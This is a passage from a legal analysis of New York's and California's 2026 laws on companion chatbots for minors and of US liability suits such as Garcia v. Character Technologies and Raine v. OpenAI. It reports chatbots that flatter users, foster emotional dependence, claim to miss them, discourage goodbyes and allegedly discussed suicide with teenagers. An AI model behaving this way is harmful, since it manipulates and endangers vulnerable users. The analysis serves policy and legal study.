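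The wording is severe for a system that picks its words partly at random. Suppose an operator has trained its chatbot so that only 1 in 10,000 replies to minors contains flattery. If the chatbot sends 10 million replies a day to minors in New York, 1,000 of them will contain flattery. The maximum civil penalty is $25,000 per violation, so the operator could owe up to $25 million for one day if a court counted each of those replies as a violation, but at most $25,000 if it counted the faulty feature as a single violation.

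Article 48 does not specify which count is right. The operator could argue that the law bans design features, and that an occasional slip is a failure of the design rather than part of it. The attorney general could reply that the operator chose to sell a system with probabilistic outputs. The law has no general defence for a company that took reasonable care to prevent the banned outputs.

### Twelve hours or a previous session

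The memory rule in item f has two separate limits, and the chatbot may not use information that exceeds either one. If a boy mentions at 8 am that he is nervous about a swimming race, the chatbot may not use this at 9 pm, even if he has kept the same conversation open all day. If he closes the app at 5 pm and reopens it ten minutes later, the chatbot may not use what he told it before, provided closing the app ended the session.

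It is uncertain whether it did, because the law does not define a session. An operator might end one when the user closes the app, starts a new chat or stays silent for half an hour. A generous definition would help the operator only a little, since the information becomes unusable after 12 hours anyway. The missing definition matters for breaks within a day, such as the gap between a conversation after school and another before bed.

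The rule also covers more than memory features. When a user reopens last week's chat, the software normally feeds the whole conversation back to the model. If the conversation contains personal matters, the operator may have to remove or mask them before the model continues, although the user can still read them on the screen. The phrase "personal to the user" is also undefined. It surely covers a quarrel with a friend, but may not cover a record that a pupil keeps forgetting to carry the minus sign.

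At the signing, Hochul said that chatbots would no longer be able to "keep" sensitive information about a minor's health, according to LaCasse. The law's text forbids using the information but does not itself require deletion, so the operator may still have it on its servers.

### Coverage, age checks and penalties in New York

Article 48 covers any generative AI system with a language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", a far broader definition than the one in New York's 2025 law. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini seem to fit it, though Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that no court or regulator has yet applied the definition to a particular product.

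The exemptions are narrow. A chatbot for customer service, efficiency, research or technical assistance is exempt only if it cannot respond on other subjects. Unlike under the 2025 law, marketing an assistant mainly for work makes no difference if it can also discuss a break-up. Systems that businesses use internally are also exempt.

An operator may offer the twelve features to a user only if it has used an approved method to establish that the user is an adult and does not actually know that the user is a minor. Until the attorney general's rules are in force, the operator can accept a user's own declaration of being a minor, but not of being an adult. It must offer more than one way to prove age, including one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. After checking a user's age, it must immediately delete the information used, unless another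 law requires the operator to keep it.

A company can avoid checking users' ages under the ban by removing the twelve features for everyone, although Yanes (2026) reports in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* that companies must verify ages. If a company keeps the features, it must check, and some teenagers will pass as adults. If an approved check mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult and the operator has no other knowledge of her age, the operator may lawfully offer her every feature on the list.

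Only the attorney general can sue. Remedies include penalties, damages, repayment of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. For a large company, losing a model could cost far more than the fines. Bot Mutiny reports that the bill originally let injured users sue for punitive damages, but under the final text they can only file complaints through a website.

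The text sets a start date of 1 January 2027, which Levy (2026) also gives in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Bot Mutiny found one news report that gave 1 June instead, and notes that the governor attached an approval memo to the bill. When New York governors sign a bill, they can negotiate changes that the legislature then passes as a chapter amendment, a procedure that MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) mentions. The published text contains no such amendment. Unless a later amendment changes the date, operators have less than a month to prepare.

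### How California came to choose risk assessment

California nearly adopted a stricter rule in 2025. AB 1064 would have prohibited operators from making a companion chatbot available to minors if it was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviours, such as encouraging self-harm or sexual interactions. The word "capable" would have made this standard hard to meet, because a persistent user can often get a language model to produce output its makers tried to prevent. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and promised to develop another that built on SB 243, the state's disclosure law.

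Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure. Other child safety groups objected to its content and to bypassing the legislature, and the two sponsors halted it. According to the Assembly committee, SB 1119 and a parallel bill sought to build on the measure's framework. OpenAI, which makes the best-known general-purpose assistant, thus had some influence on the law's starting point.

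Unlike AB 1064, SB 1119 lets an operator offer minors a chatbot that could conceivably harm them, but the operator must first assess the risk and take reasonable steps to reduce it.

### The harms and the standard of reasonableness

The enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, defines four kinds of "covered harm" that a child's use of a companion chatbot might cause:

- physical or financial harm that was reasonably foreseeable;
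- psychological or emotional harm that was reasonably foreseeable and would be severe for a "reasonable child";
- a highly offensive intrusion on privacy rights that the law protects;
- unlawful discrimination.

Psychological harm therefore has to meet a higher standard than physical harm. A broken wrist can count even if it isn't severe, but a month of unhappiness might not be severe enough to count. The reference to a reasonable child is also hard to apply, because emotional dependence may be most likely in children who are lonelier or more anxious than average. An operator could argue that its chatbot would not severely harm an ordinary 16-year-old, and a prosecutor could respond that being lonely at times is ordinary at that age.

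The operator also only has to take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks in its assessment, and reasonable measures to prevent 14 listed behaviours. In the earlier example, where the chatbot flatters the user in 1 reply out of 10,000, a California operator with good training and testing would probably have complied, even though it could face 1,000 alleged violations a day in New York.

An earlier version of SB 1119 imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of covered harm to a minor. Legislators removed this duty, so a prosecutor must now show that the operator broke one of the more specific requirements.

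### Assessment before release

From 1 July 2027, an operator must complete the assessment before it releases a new companion chatbot or makes a substantial modification, meaning an update that materially changes how the chatbot works or performs. The assessment covers how the chatbot's design, configuration and operation affect children. It must summarize the results of any evaluation of each covered harm and describe the methods used.

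The operator must cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted and name any child safety experts who helped. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it must justify doing so. That justification matters because benchmarks often test single answers, and such tests would not reveal a chatbot that gradually takes over a teenager's social life.

The version that the Assembly committee considered in July would also have required the assessment to cover the likelihood of harm, differences between age groups, children's known vulnerabilities and data from actual use. The final law does not expressly require any of these. It also gives operators a reason not to look for some risks, because they must reduce those "identified in the risk assessment". A company that never looks for emotional dependence has no duty to reduce it, unless a prosecutor can show that its assessment was not comprehensive.

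Assessment before release can also miss harms that develop slowly. If an operator tested a chatbot on volunteers for four weeks, the test would end before Dana's assistant told her that it missed her. A careful operator would also use evidence from earlier versions, but the law doesn't set a minimum length for a trial. After release, operators must give outsiders a way to report incidents, but they don't have to follow a sample of teenagers for months.

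### The fixed protections in SB 1119

SB 1119 also sets some rules that don't depend on the operator's own assessment. For users under 18, the chatbot must by default send no push notifications, end a continuous session after one hour and limit total use to two hours a day. Only a parent who has linked an account can change these settings.

Persistent conversational memory, meaning the use of earlier conversations in later ones, must also be off by default. The law makes an exception for users aged 16 or 17 if the operator has effective controls, for example to stop the chatbot from recalling conversations on subjects identified as risky. Users of that age may also continue an old chat if the operator doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. New York's law leaves the question of persistent memory open.

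Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 behaviours, and several of these are as much about the relationship as anything in Article 48. They include expressing romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, claiming to understand the child through a special relationship, encouraging reliance for emotional support, discouraging breaks, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. Operators must also act against praise or flattery that is excessive for its context.

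That last rule is clearer than New York's ban on sycophancy, but it doesn't cover all sycophantic behavior. The final version mentions only praise and flattery, whereas the July version covered validation of a user's preferences that served mainly to increase engagement. A chatbot that agreed with Dana about every quarrel without complimenting her would be sycophantic, but it might not break the rule.

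SB 1119 also repeals the SB 243 duties that apply when an operator knows a user is a minor, including the break reminder every three hours. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) notes that most California statutes take effect on 1 January of the following year, and the repeal has no later date. The replacement duties start on 1 July 2027. California may therefore have no specific requirement for break reminders in the first half of 2027, unless legislators close the gap.

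### Audits and lawsuits in California

Operators must have their first child safety audit by 1 January 2029, or before they first release a chatbot if that is later. Further audits follow every two years. An operator also needs an audit before making any substantial modification that it has itself assessed as increasing the risk to children. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, and this exemption probably covers many specialized companion apps.

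The auditor must be independent, have no financial interest in the operator, and sign the report under penalty of perjury. The operator cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The operator publishes a high-level summary and sends a more detailed one to the attorney general, who can request the full report for cause. The full report remains confidential.

Auditors have to describe the operator's policies, how well it followed them and what it did to test whether its protections worked. The audit examines the company's compliance, and only indirectly how the chatbot affects its users. An operator that documented every required step could pass even if some teenagers had become dependent on its chatbot.

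Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If an operator negligently failed to switch off push notifications for 2,000 children, the maximum would be $10 million. Counting by child makes the maximum easier to calculate than in New York, where it is unclear whether to count features, users or replies.

A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can also sue for damages and legal fees if the operator breaks the rules on the crisis protocol, default settings, notices or forbidden behaviours. They cannot use this right to sue just because the operator did a poor risk assessment or skipped an audit. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Legislators dropped the punitive damages that the July version allowed.

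### Oregon and Washington

Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225, both 2026 laws due to take effect in January 2027, combine features of the two designs. They target specific ways that chatbots keep young users engaged, as New York does, but they follow California in requiring operators to take reasonable measures rather than guarantee results.

Washington's law targets "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. Its examples include excessive praise meant to create attachment, and simulated loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave. Oregon's law also addresses guilt when a user wants to leave, as well as rewards that operators use to keep minors engaged. California legislators had cut a similar provision on rewards from SB 243.

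The purpose of a technique matters more in these laws than in New York's Article 48. Saying "Well done" after a correct algebra answer is not obviously meant to create attachment, but an operator in New York must consider whether it is flattery. However, purpose can be difficult to prove, particularly if the chatbot learned the behaviour from users' ratings.

Washington and Oregon both let injured people sue. Washington does so through its Consumer Protection Act, which the attorney general also enforces. In Oregon, a successful plaintiff can recover at least $1,000 per violation. A family must still show an injury, but it doesn't have to prove the dollar value of a teenager's distress.

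### The peanut allergy

Suppose a 14-year-old tells his assistant in September that he is severely allergic to peanuts. In October he asks for a noodle recipe to cook for his family. The usual recipe contains peanut butter. An assistant with memory could leave it out and explain why.

New York's memory rule forbids this because the allergy concerns his physical health and he disclosed it more than 12 hours earlier, in a previous session. The rule has no exception for safety. A settings page where he could enter his allergies wouldn't help, since the information would still come from him and would be more than 12 hours old by the next day. An operator might get around the rule by asking a parent to enter the allergy, because the rule covers only information "acquired from the user".

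The assistant can protect him more simply, and without memory, by printing "contains peanuts" above the recipe for everyone, as food packaging does, or by asking about allergies whenever someone wants to cook. If a company already shows such warnings, the rule would be fairly harmless in this case.

General warnings work less well when the danger depends on a person's history. Suppose a girl who once said she was skipping lunch asks how many calories are in a banana. Her earlier message is the only reason to respond with care, and New York's law prevents the assistant from using it. Adding a warning about eating disorders to every answer to that question would annoy nearly everyone and might not help her.

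California's definition of persistent memory excludes information necessary for a child's safety, so an assistant there may use both the allergy and the skipped lunches. It also excludes information that enables a user's preferences, including in educational settings. Operators could stretch these exceptions by describing almost any disclosure as relevant to safety, but the exceptions are narrower than allowing all memory and avoid the most obvious mistakes.

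New York's attorney general is unlikely to sue over a peanut warning, but a company facing penalties of $25,000 may not want to rely on her discretion. Switching off memory for minors is cheaper than working out which memories she would allow. A safety exception like California's would be worth adding.

### Dana under both laws

Suppose both laws are fully in force, the operator knows Dana is 16, and her parents have not changed any settings. Her assistant counts as a covered AI companion in New York and probably as a companion chatbot in California.

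| Week | New York, Article 48 | California, SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: homework, 20 minutes | No violation, unless it flatters her essay | No violation |
| 3: it raises the quarrel unasked | Violates the memory rule, and perhaps the rule on unasked emotional content | Depends on the operator's controls on memory |
| 5: it missed her and understands her better than her friends do; 90 minutes | Suggests human emotion and implies a personal relationship | Claims emotion and special understanding; the one-hour session limit applies |
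| 6: "already leaving?"; 2 hours | Perhaps an emotional appeal | Perhaps discourages a break; she reaches the daily limit |
| 8: 3 hours, no friends | No limit on time | The assistant stops after 2 hours |

New York's law would apply earliest in Dana's case. An inspector could open an account as a 16-year-old, describe a quarrel and return the next day. If the assistant brought up the quarrel, the attorney general would have a case in week 3, before Dana had lost any friends, and wouldn't have to prove why she later lost them. No other approach that is already law in China, the EU or the United States does this so directly.

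The California result in week 3 is less predictable. At 16, Dana is old enough for the exception on memory, so the assistant might remember the quarrel if the operator had put the required controls in place. Those controls must cover subjects the operator itself considers risky. The operator would probably include self-harm but might not think to include an argument between friends.

Week 5 is simpler because the sentence about understanding her better than her friends closely matches the claims of special understanding that California prohibits. It also implies the personal relationship that New York forbids. One such reply would not prove that a California operator had failed to take reasonable measures, but the case would be strong if testers got similar replies from many accounts.

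California's time limits provide some protection that New York's list lacks, because they would apply even if every sentence were harmless. But the two-hour limit would only just take effect in week 6. Dana could also open another company's chatbot when her time ran out, because the limit covers only chatbots under one operator's control. The law also does not specify how long a pause must last to end a continuous session.

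Neither law would necessarily have preserved Dana's friendships. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people grew less comfortable asking friends for advice even without personalization. An assistant that never claims to miss anyone is still patient, free and available at any hour. Banning these features removes some plausible causes of harm, but nobody has yet shown how much harm that prevents.

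New York's law would not give Dana a right to sue for compensation. In California, she would need to show that a violation of one of the fixed protections caused her serious emotional distress. That would be difficult because she seemed content with her assistant for eight weeks.

### Vague terms and lost tools

Gluck told Levy that New York's law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, if a pupil asks which of two opening sentences is better, the answer may be a personal opinion, which the law bans even when the user asks for one. The operator could have the assistant say that the first sentence is shorter and states the argument sooner. That is probably a judgment about the text rather than a personal opinion, but the law doesn't define the difference.

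It is similarly unclear when a chatbot may ask about a user's emotions. New York allows a direct response to a girl who writes that she feels miserable. Asking how long she has felt that way may go beyond a direct response, although a school counsellor would ask. A cautious operator might have its chatbot give her a hotline number and change the subject. A RAND study that Yanes cites found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

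Business groups also worry about what minors would lose. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports significant opposition from technology and business groups. Tutoring is one use that the restrictions could affect. An assistant that calls itself a pupil's tutor may imply a professional relationship or an authority role. One that plays a shopkeeper so that a pupil can practise Spanish suggests that it is a fictional human. If records of a pupil's mistakes count as personal matters, the assistant also could not carry them over from one lesson to the next. The exemption for research and technical assistance does not mention education, and would in any case cover only a tutor that could not respond on other topics.

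A broad reading of the law would still allow much tutoring. An assistant can explain fractions, mark an exercise and set another one without claiming a profession or remembering earlier lessons. A pupil could paste in old mistakes at the start of each lesson. But minors would lose memory and role-play, which are among the advantages that a chatbot has over a textbook.

Supporters mostly answer by pointing to the deaths of teenagers. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, said that legislators could no longer look parents in the eye and tell them that they were not taking their children's safety seriously. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called offering children such features "reckless endangerment". These are good reasons to ban encouragement of suicide, but weaker ones for banning a fictional shopkeeper.

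A better reply to the charge of vagueness is that the attorney general can make rules to carry out the law. She could explain, for example, that praise for a correct answer is not flattery, or define a session. A very precise statute would also be easy to evade, because an operator could train its model to replace the listed phrases with others that have the same effect. Broad terms with detailed rules may be the best compromise, but the attorney general would need to issue the rules soon to help companies before January.

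In California, opponents complained more about cost. According to the Assembly committee, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the July version too prescriptive and burdensome, TechNet objected to its overlap with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network worried that it would hurt startups. The final text removes some of the overlap and delays audits for smaller companies. Some child safety groups had wanted a stronger bill. Buffy Wicks, a coauthor, said in a California State Senate press release that the negotiators had "held the line on the essential safeguards".

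### Influence over the definition of a companion

For an operator, a law's definition of a companion can matter more than any single duty. A law that covers only products sold for friendship excludes general-purpose assistants, while one that covers any chatbot with ongoing, adaptive responses applies to nearly all of them. Large technology companies therefore have a strong interest in how legislators write the definition. NPR has reported on Google's part in drafting state chatbot bills, and Google's assistant, Gemini, is the kind of product whose coverage depends on that definition.

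The Tech Oversight Project (2026) claims that the technology industry "killed or gutted" chatbot safety bills in state after state that year. It credits New York's legislators with resisting the industry, and notes that they developed Article 48 with the attorney general and passed it unanimously. The group campaigns against the power of large technology companies, so it has reason to describe the contest starkly.

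Industry involvement does not by itself make a definition wrong. Companies know which products a draft would cover by accident, such as a bank's help desk, and legislators need that information. A definition should be judged by whether it excludes assistants that people demonstrably use as companions. New York's 2025 exemption for systems marketed mainly for efficiency comes close to excluding them. Article 48 includes them, but it also covers many conversations that have nothing to do with companionship.

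### What happens to adults

Article 48 does not limit what a companion chatbot may offer an adult in New York who passes an age check, so it can still flatter him, remember his divorce and say it loves him. The notices and crisis referrals of the 2025 law still apply. Operators must treat an adult who refuses the check like a minor. Some people will refuse because they don't want to connect their identity with what they tell a chatbot, and they may include those who confide the most. The option of an anonymous check should help, if operators make it easy to find.

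Companies may also decide that a separate version of an assistant for adults is not worth the effort. If an operator removed the twelve features for everyone, adults would lose companions that the law allows them, as happened to Doubao's users in China.

California expects operators to learn a user's age bracket mainly from a signal sent by the operating system or app store, which is less intrusive than asking each user for identification. An operator can instead give everyone the protections meant for children. A 45-year-old could then have his conversations cut off after two hours a day until the operator actually knew he was an adult.

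Neither law addresses dependence in users whom the operator has identified as adults. SB 1119 covers only harms to children, and Article 48 lifts its ban once the age check is complete. If Dana's eight weeks began on her eighteenth birthday, neither law would prohibit her assistant from raising the quarrel, saying that it missed her or asking why she was leaving.

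## The chatbot as a defective product: US liability suits

New York's and California's newest laws protect minors from behaviour that legislators anticipated, and they barely cover adults. Product liability law protects people of any age and doesn't depend on a list of prohibited behaviours. An injured person sues the product's maker, and a court decides whether the design was unreasonably dangerous. A jury can therefore find a feature defective even if no statute mentions it, but only after someone has been injured, and only if that person can prove what caused the injury.

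### How a court finds a product defective

In a negligence suit, the injured person must prove that the company was careless. Under strict liability, she only has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, however careful the company was. Most suits against chatbot companies allege a design defect, a failure to warn, or both, and they usually add a negligence claim in case the court rejects strict liability.

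American states use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in any foreseeable use. A kettle whose handle melts fails this test, and a jury can recognize that without an engineer's help. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the design's danger against its benefits and the cost of making it safer.

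Suppose a company sells a heater without a switch that cuts the power when the heater tips over. One heater in 100,000 starts a fire, and the average fire does $500,000 of damage, so the expected loss is $5 per heater. A $2 switch would prevent four fires in five and save $4 per heater. In symbols, the design fails when

B < ΔP × L

where B is the cost of the safer design per heater, ΔP the amount by which it reduces the probability of an injury, and L the size of the loss. Here 2 is less than 0.000008 × 500,000 = 4. Juries rarely calculate like this, but lawyers on both sides argue about the same three quantities.

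The switch is a safer alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have reduced the danger while keeping the product useful. Many states require the claimant to identify one. Florida does not, and relies more on consumer expectations. California lets the claimant use either the consumer-expectations test or the risk-utility test. If she chooses risk-utility and shows that the design caused her injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

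In a failure-to-warn claim, the claimant argues that the company should have told people about a danger it knew or ought to have known about. Every claim also requires causation, which usually means showing that the defect more likely than not contributed to the injury and that the injury was a foreseeable kind of result.

### What Megan Garcia alleged

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. He killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a decision of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out her allegations. The judge had to accept them as true at that stage, and no jury ever tested them.

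According to the complaint, Sewell talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones* and became addicted within a couple of months. He wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with the character Daenerys and could not go a single day without her. He left the basketball team, spent more time alone in his bedroom and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. Daenerys asked him to stay faithful and not to "entertain the romantic or sexual interests of other women". A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media.

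His parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the character he would come home to her. The character asked him to come as soon as possible, and he died shortly afterwards.

A content filter could have caught some of this, because the complaint also describes sexual conversations with a minor and remarks about suicide. But the last exchange does not mention death, so a filter applied to it alone would probably have classified it as romantic.

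Garcia's case against Google depended on the app's history. She alleged that the founders had developed an earlier conversational model at Google, that Google had refused to release it to the public for safety reasons, and that Google later supplied their startup with the specialized computing it needed. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the startup's model and rehired both founders.

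### The ruling of May 2025

The defendants asked the court to throw the case out before trial. They argued that the app was a service rather than a product, and that free speech barred every claim. Judge Anne Conway rejected most of their motions, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Her decisions on the main claims were these:

| Claim | Decision | Main reason |
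|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Went ahead in part | The app is a product so far as the claims concern its design |
| Negligence | Went ahead | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control |
| Negligence through breach of a Florida law on simulated sexual activity | Went ahead | Neither side had argued the point in enough detail to settle it |
| Failure to warn | Went ahead | Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the dangers |
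| Deceptive trade practices | Went ahead | Characters allegedly insisted that they were real people |
| Unjust enrichment | Went ahead | Access to the app may not have been adequate payment for Sewell's data |
| Aiding and abetting, against Google | Went ahead | Google may have known that the product was defective |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The complaint alleged no physical contact, and the conduct was not aimed at Garcia |

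The hardest question was whether the chatbot was a product, because American courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. Parents who had sued over violent video games and a role-playing game had lost because the alleged harm came from what the games expressed. But in 2022 a Florida trial court had held that the Lyft app was a product, in a suit by a man who claimed that its design had distracted the driver who hit him.

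Conway took the same approach as the Lyft court. Garcia complained about particular conversations, but she also alleged that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She therefore treated the app as a product for claims that arose from those defects, but not for claims that arose from "ideas or expressions within the app".

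A ruling of this kind decides only that a case may continue. It does not bind other courts or settle whether the design was defective or caused Sewell's death. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the judge could not consider at this stage any evidence of what Google did to correct the problems after it declined to release the model in 2021.

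### The settlement

Garcia's case settled before either side could prove its claims. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had reached an agreement with Character.AI, its founders and Google, as Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings, and the parties did not disclose the terms.

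Accounts differ on when the case ended. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026) reports that the court dismissed it in January but gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) dates the settlement and dismissal to October. Probably the January dismissal was provisional and the final one followed in October.

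### When the defect is how the chatbot talks

Conway's line between design and expression is easy to apply to an age check, since a company can add one without changing any character's dialogue. It is much harder to apply to the behaviour that matters most in a relationship harm, because a chatbot's flattery and its displays of jealousy and reluctance to let a user go consist almost entirely of words.

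The ruling shows how hard it is to separate design from expression. Conway counted human mannerisms as design, including hesitations such as "Uhm" and "Heh", but these are expressions within the app, though hardly ideas. Her reasoning that the design made the conversations possible also reaches too far, because every reply a chatbot gives depends on its design. A claimant could therefore turn any complaint about a sentence into a complaint about the system that generated it, and the exception for ideas and expressions would exclude nothing.

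The defendants' position has the opposite problem. If all of a chatbot's words count as expression, a company could train it to plead with every user who tries to leave, and measure how much longer they stay, without the pleading counting as a design choice.

A workable line might depend on whether the claimant can describe the defect without objecting to a particular idea. Applied to features that have come up in lawsuits and research, it would give roughly these results:

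| Alleged defect | Design or expression? |
|---|---|
| No age check | Design |
| Memory switched on by default | Design |
| Agreement with the user, whichever side of a quarrel the user is on | Probably design, because it is a pattern that holds for any subject |
| Pressure on users who say goodbye | Probably design, if it happens across many conversations |
| A character who is written to be jealous | Disputed, because novelists and game writers create such characters too |
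| A single remark about suicide | Expression, unless the claim is that the system lacked a safeguard |

Research by De Freitas and colleagues shows that this can work in practice. They measured the effect of a companion chatbot's replies to goodbyes without judging any opinion. To prove sycophancy, a claimant could describe the same quarrel to the model from each side and compare the answers, as an official in China could to prove pandering.

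The jealous character is the defence's strongest example. A court that calls jealousy a design defect in a chatbot has to explain why a jealous heroine in an interactive novel is different. The best answer is probably that the novel does not adapt to one reader's loneliness over ten months. Judge Conway did not have to decide that question, and no appeal court has reviewed her ruling.

### Raine v. OpenAI

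The next prominent case concerned a general-purpose assistant. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and killed himself in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court that August. Their claims include strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, negligence, unfair business practices and wrongful death.

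The complaint alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to foster psychological dependence through human-like mannerisms, constant availability, a memory that stored intimate details, and sycophancy that affirmed whatever he felt. It also alleges that ChatGPT told Adam his brother had met only the version of Adam he let him see, while ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend. Dana's assistant tells her something very similar in week 5.

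The Raines plead both design tests. They argue that an ordinary family would not expect a homework helper to cultivate a teenager's trust and then discuss suicide methods with him, and that safer designs were available. The designs they propose include refusals that users cannot bypass, automatic shutoffs for conversations about self-harm, age checks and alerts to parents.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 court filing, it blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, which its terms forbid minors to use without a parent's consent. The company also argued that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

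A content-category rule could reach much of what the complaint alleges. According to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, and nothing stopped the conversations. If that is true, the filter worked and the company failed to act on it. A jury could find OpenAI liable for that failure without deciding whether memory or sycophancy is a defect, so even a win for the Raines might leave that question largely open for someone like Dana, whose conversations never set off a filter.

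### What the social-media suits supplied

The lawyers in these cases borrowed much of their approach from suits against social media companies. US law generally protects a platform from liability for what its users post, so families who said that Instagram or YouTube had harmed their children sued over features, such as endless feeds and notifications, rather than posts. In 2023, a federal court in California accepted that the alleged defects in such features could support product liability claims, a ruling that Conway cited. The Los Angeles judge in charge of California's state cases was more doubtful, and allowed negligence claims but not strict liability claims.

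Courts with thousands of similar suits often try a few first as test cases, called bellwethers, to show both sides how juries are likely to decide. The first Los Angeles trial began in January 2026, after TikTok and Snap had settled (Associated Press, *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial*, 2026). The jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). It awarded $6 million. Both companies have appealed (Twin Cities News Talk, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

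No second Los Angeles verdict followed. One teenager withdrew his suit five days before his trial (Law360, *Teen Drops Meta Mental Health Suit Ahead Of Bellwether Trial*), and another dropped hers against Meta, Google and Snap in August (Claims Journal, *Teen Drops Lawsuit Against Meta, Google and Snap Ahead of Trial*, 2026). Meta settled with two more plaintiffs in October (CBS News, *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*, 2026). Snap settled with the same two plaintiffs during jury selection in early November, which ended the trial (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

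The state governments did better. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended another trial and resolved claims by nearly every state. It also promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

The $6 million verdict shows that a jury can accept that a design addicted a child and injured her, even where no single post is to blame. That helps people who sue chatbot companies. But design is harder to separate from expression in a chatbot than in a social media feed, because an engineer can remove endless scrolling without changing any post, while making a chatbot less flattering changes what it writes. Chatbot companies do, however, have a harder time blaming someone else for the content than social media companies do, since their own systems generate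 the replies.

### Suits by state governments

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and the Canadian province of British Columbia sued in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). By then the company also faced dozens of private suits.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They rely on consumer protection laws, which prohibit unfair and deceptive business practices, rather than on product liability. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, while appearing agreeable and compassionate. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities.

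Arizona alleges a relationship harm, and consumer protection law is fairly well suited to such claims. A state can compare what the company told the public about safety with how the product behaved across many conversations, and ask for penalties and a court order to change the product. It does not have to prove what caused a particular teenager's injury. However, most of the money usually goes to the state rather than to injured families.

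OpenAI answered that it has built protections for teenagers into ChatGPT, including break reminders. It told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. These figures are compatible with serious harm to a few. If 97 teenagers in 100 used ChatGPT for 8 minutes a day and the other three used it for three hours, as Dana does, the average would be about 13 minutes.

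According to Jones, Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI failed to get parents' consent for children under 13, used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model, and concealed this.

As of early December 2026, no US court is publicly known to have held a chatbot company liable for injuring someone through its conversations. The cases have produced preliminary rulings and settlements. Settlements compensate families, and the threat of having to settle gives companies a reason to change their products, but settlements don't create a rule about which designs are defective.

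### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company in the best-known of these cases, filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and may soon have little left for plaintiffs to recover. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

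Lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's financial trouble. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites figures from 404 Media's report on the chief executive's court declaration. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August. Its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. It would probably have struggled even without the lawsuits, so the bankruptcy is poor evidence that liability drives companion apps out of business.

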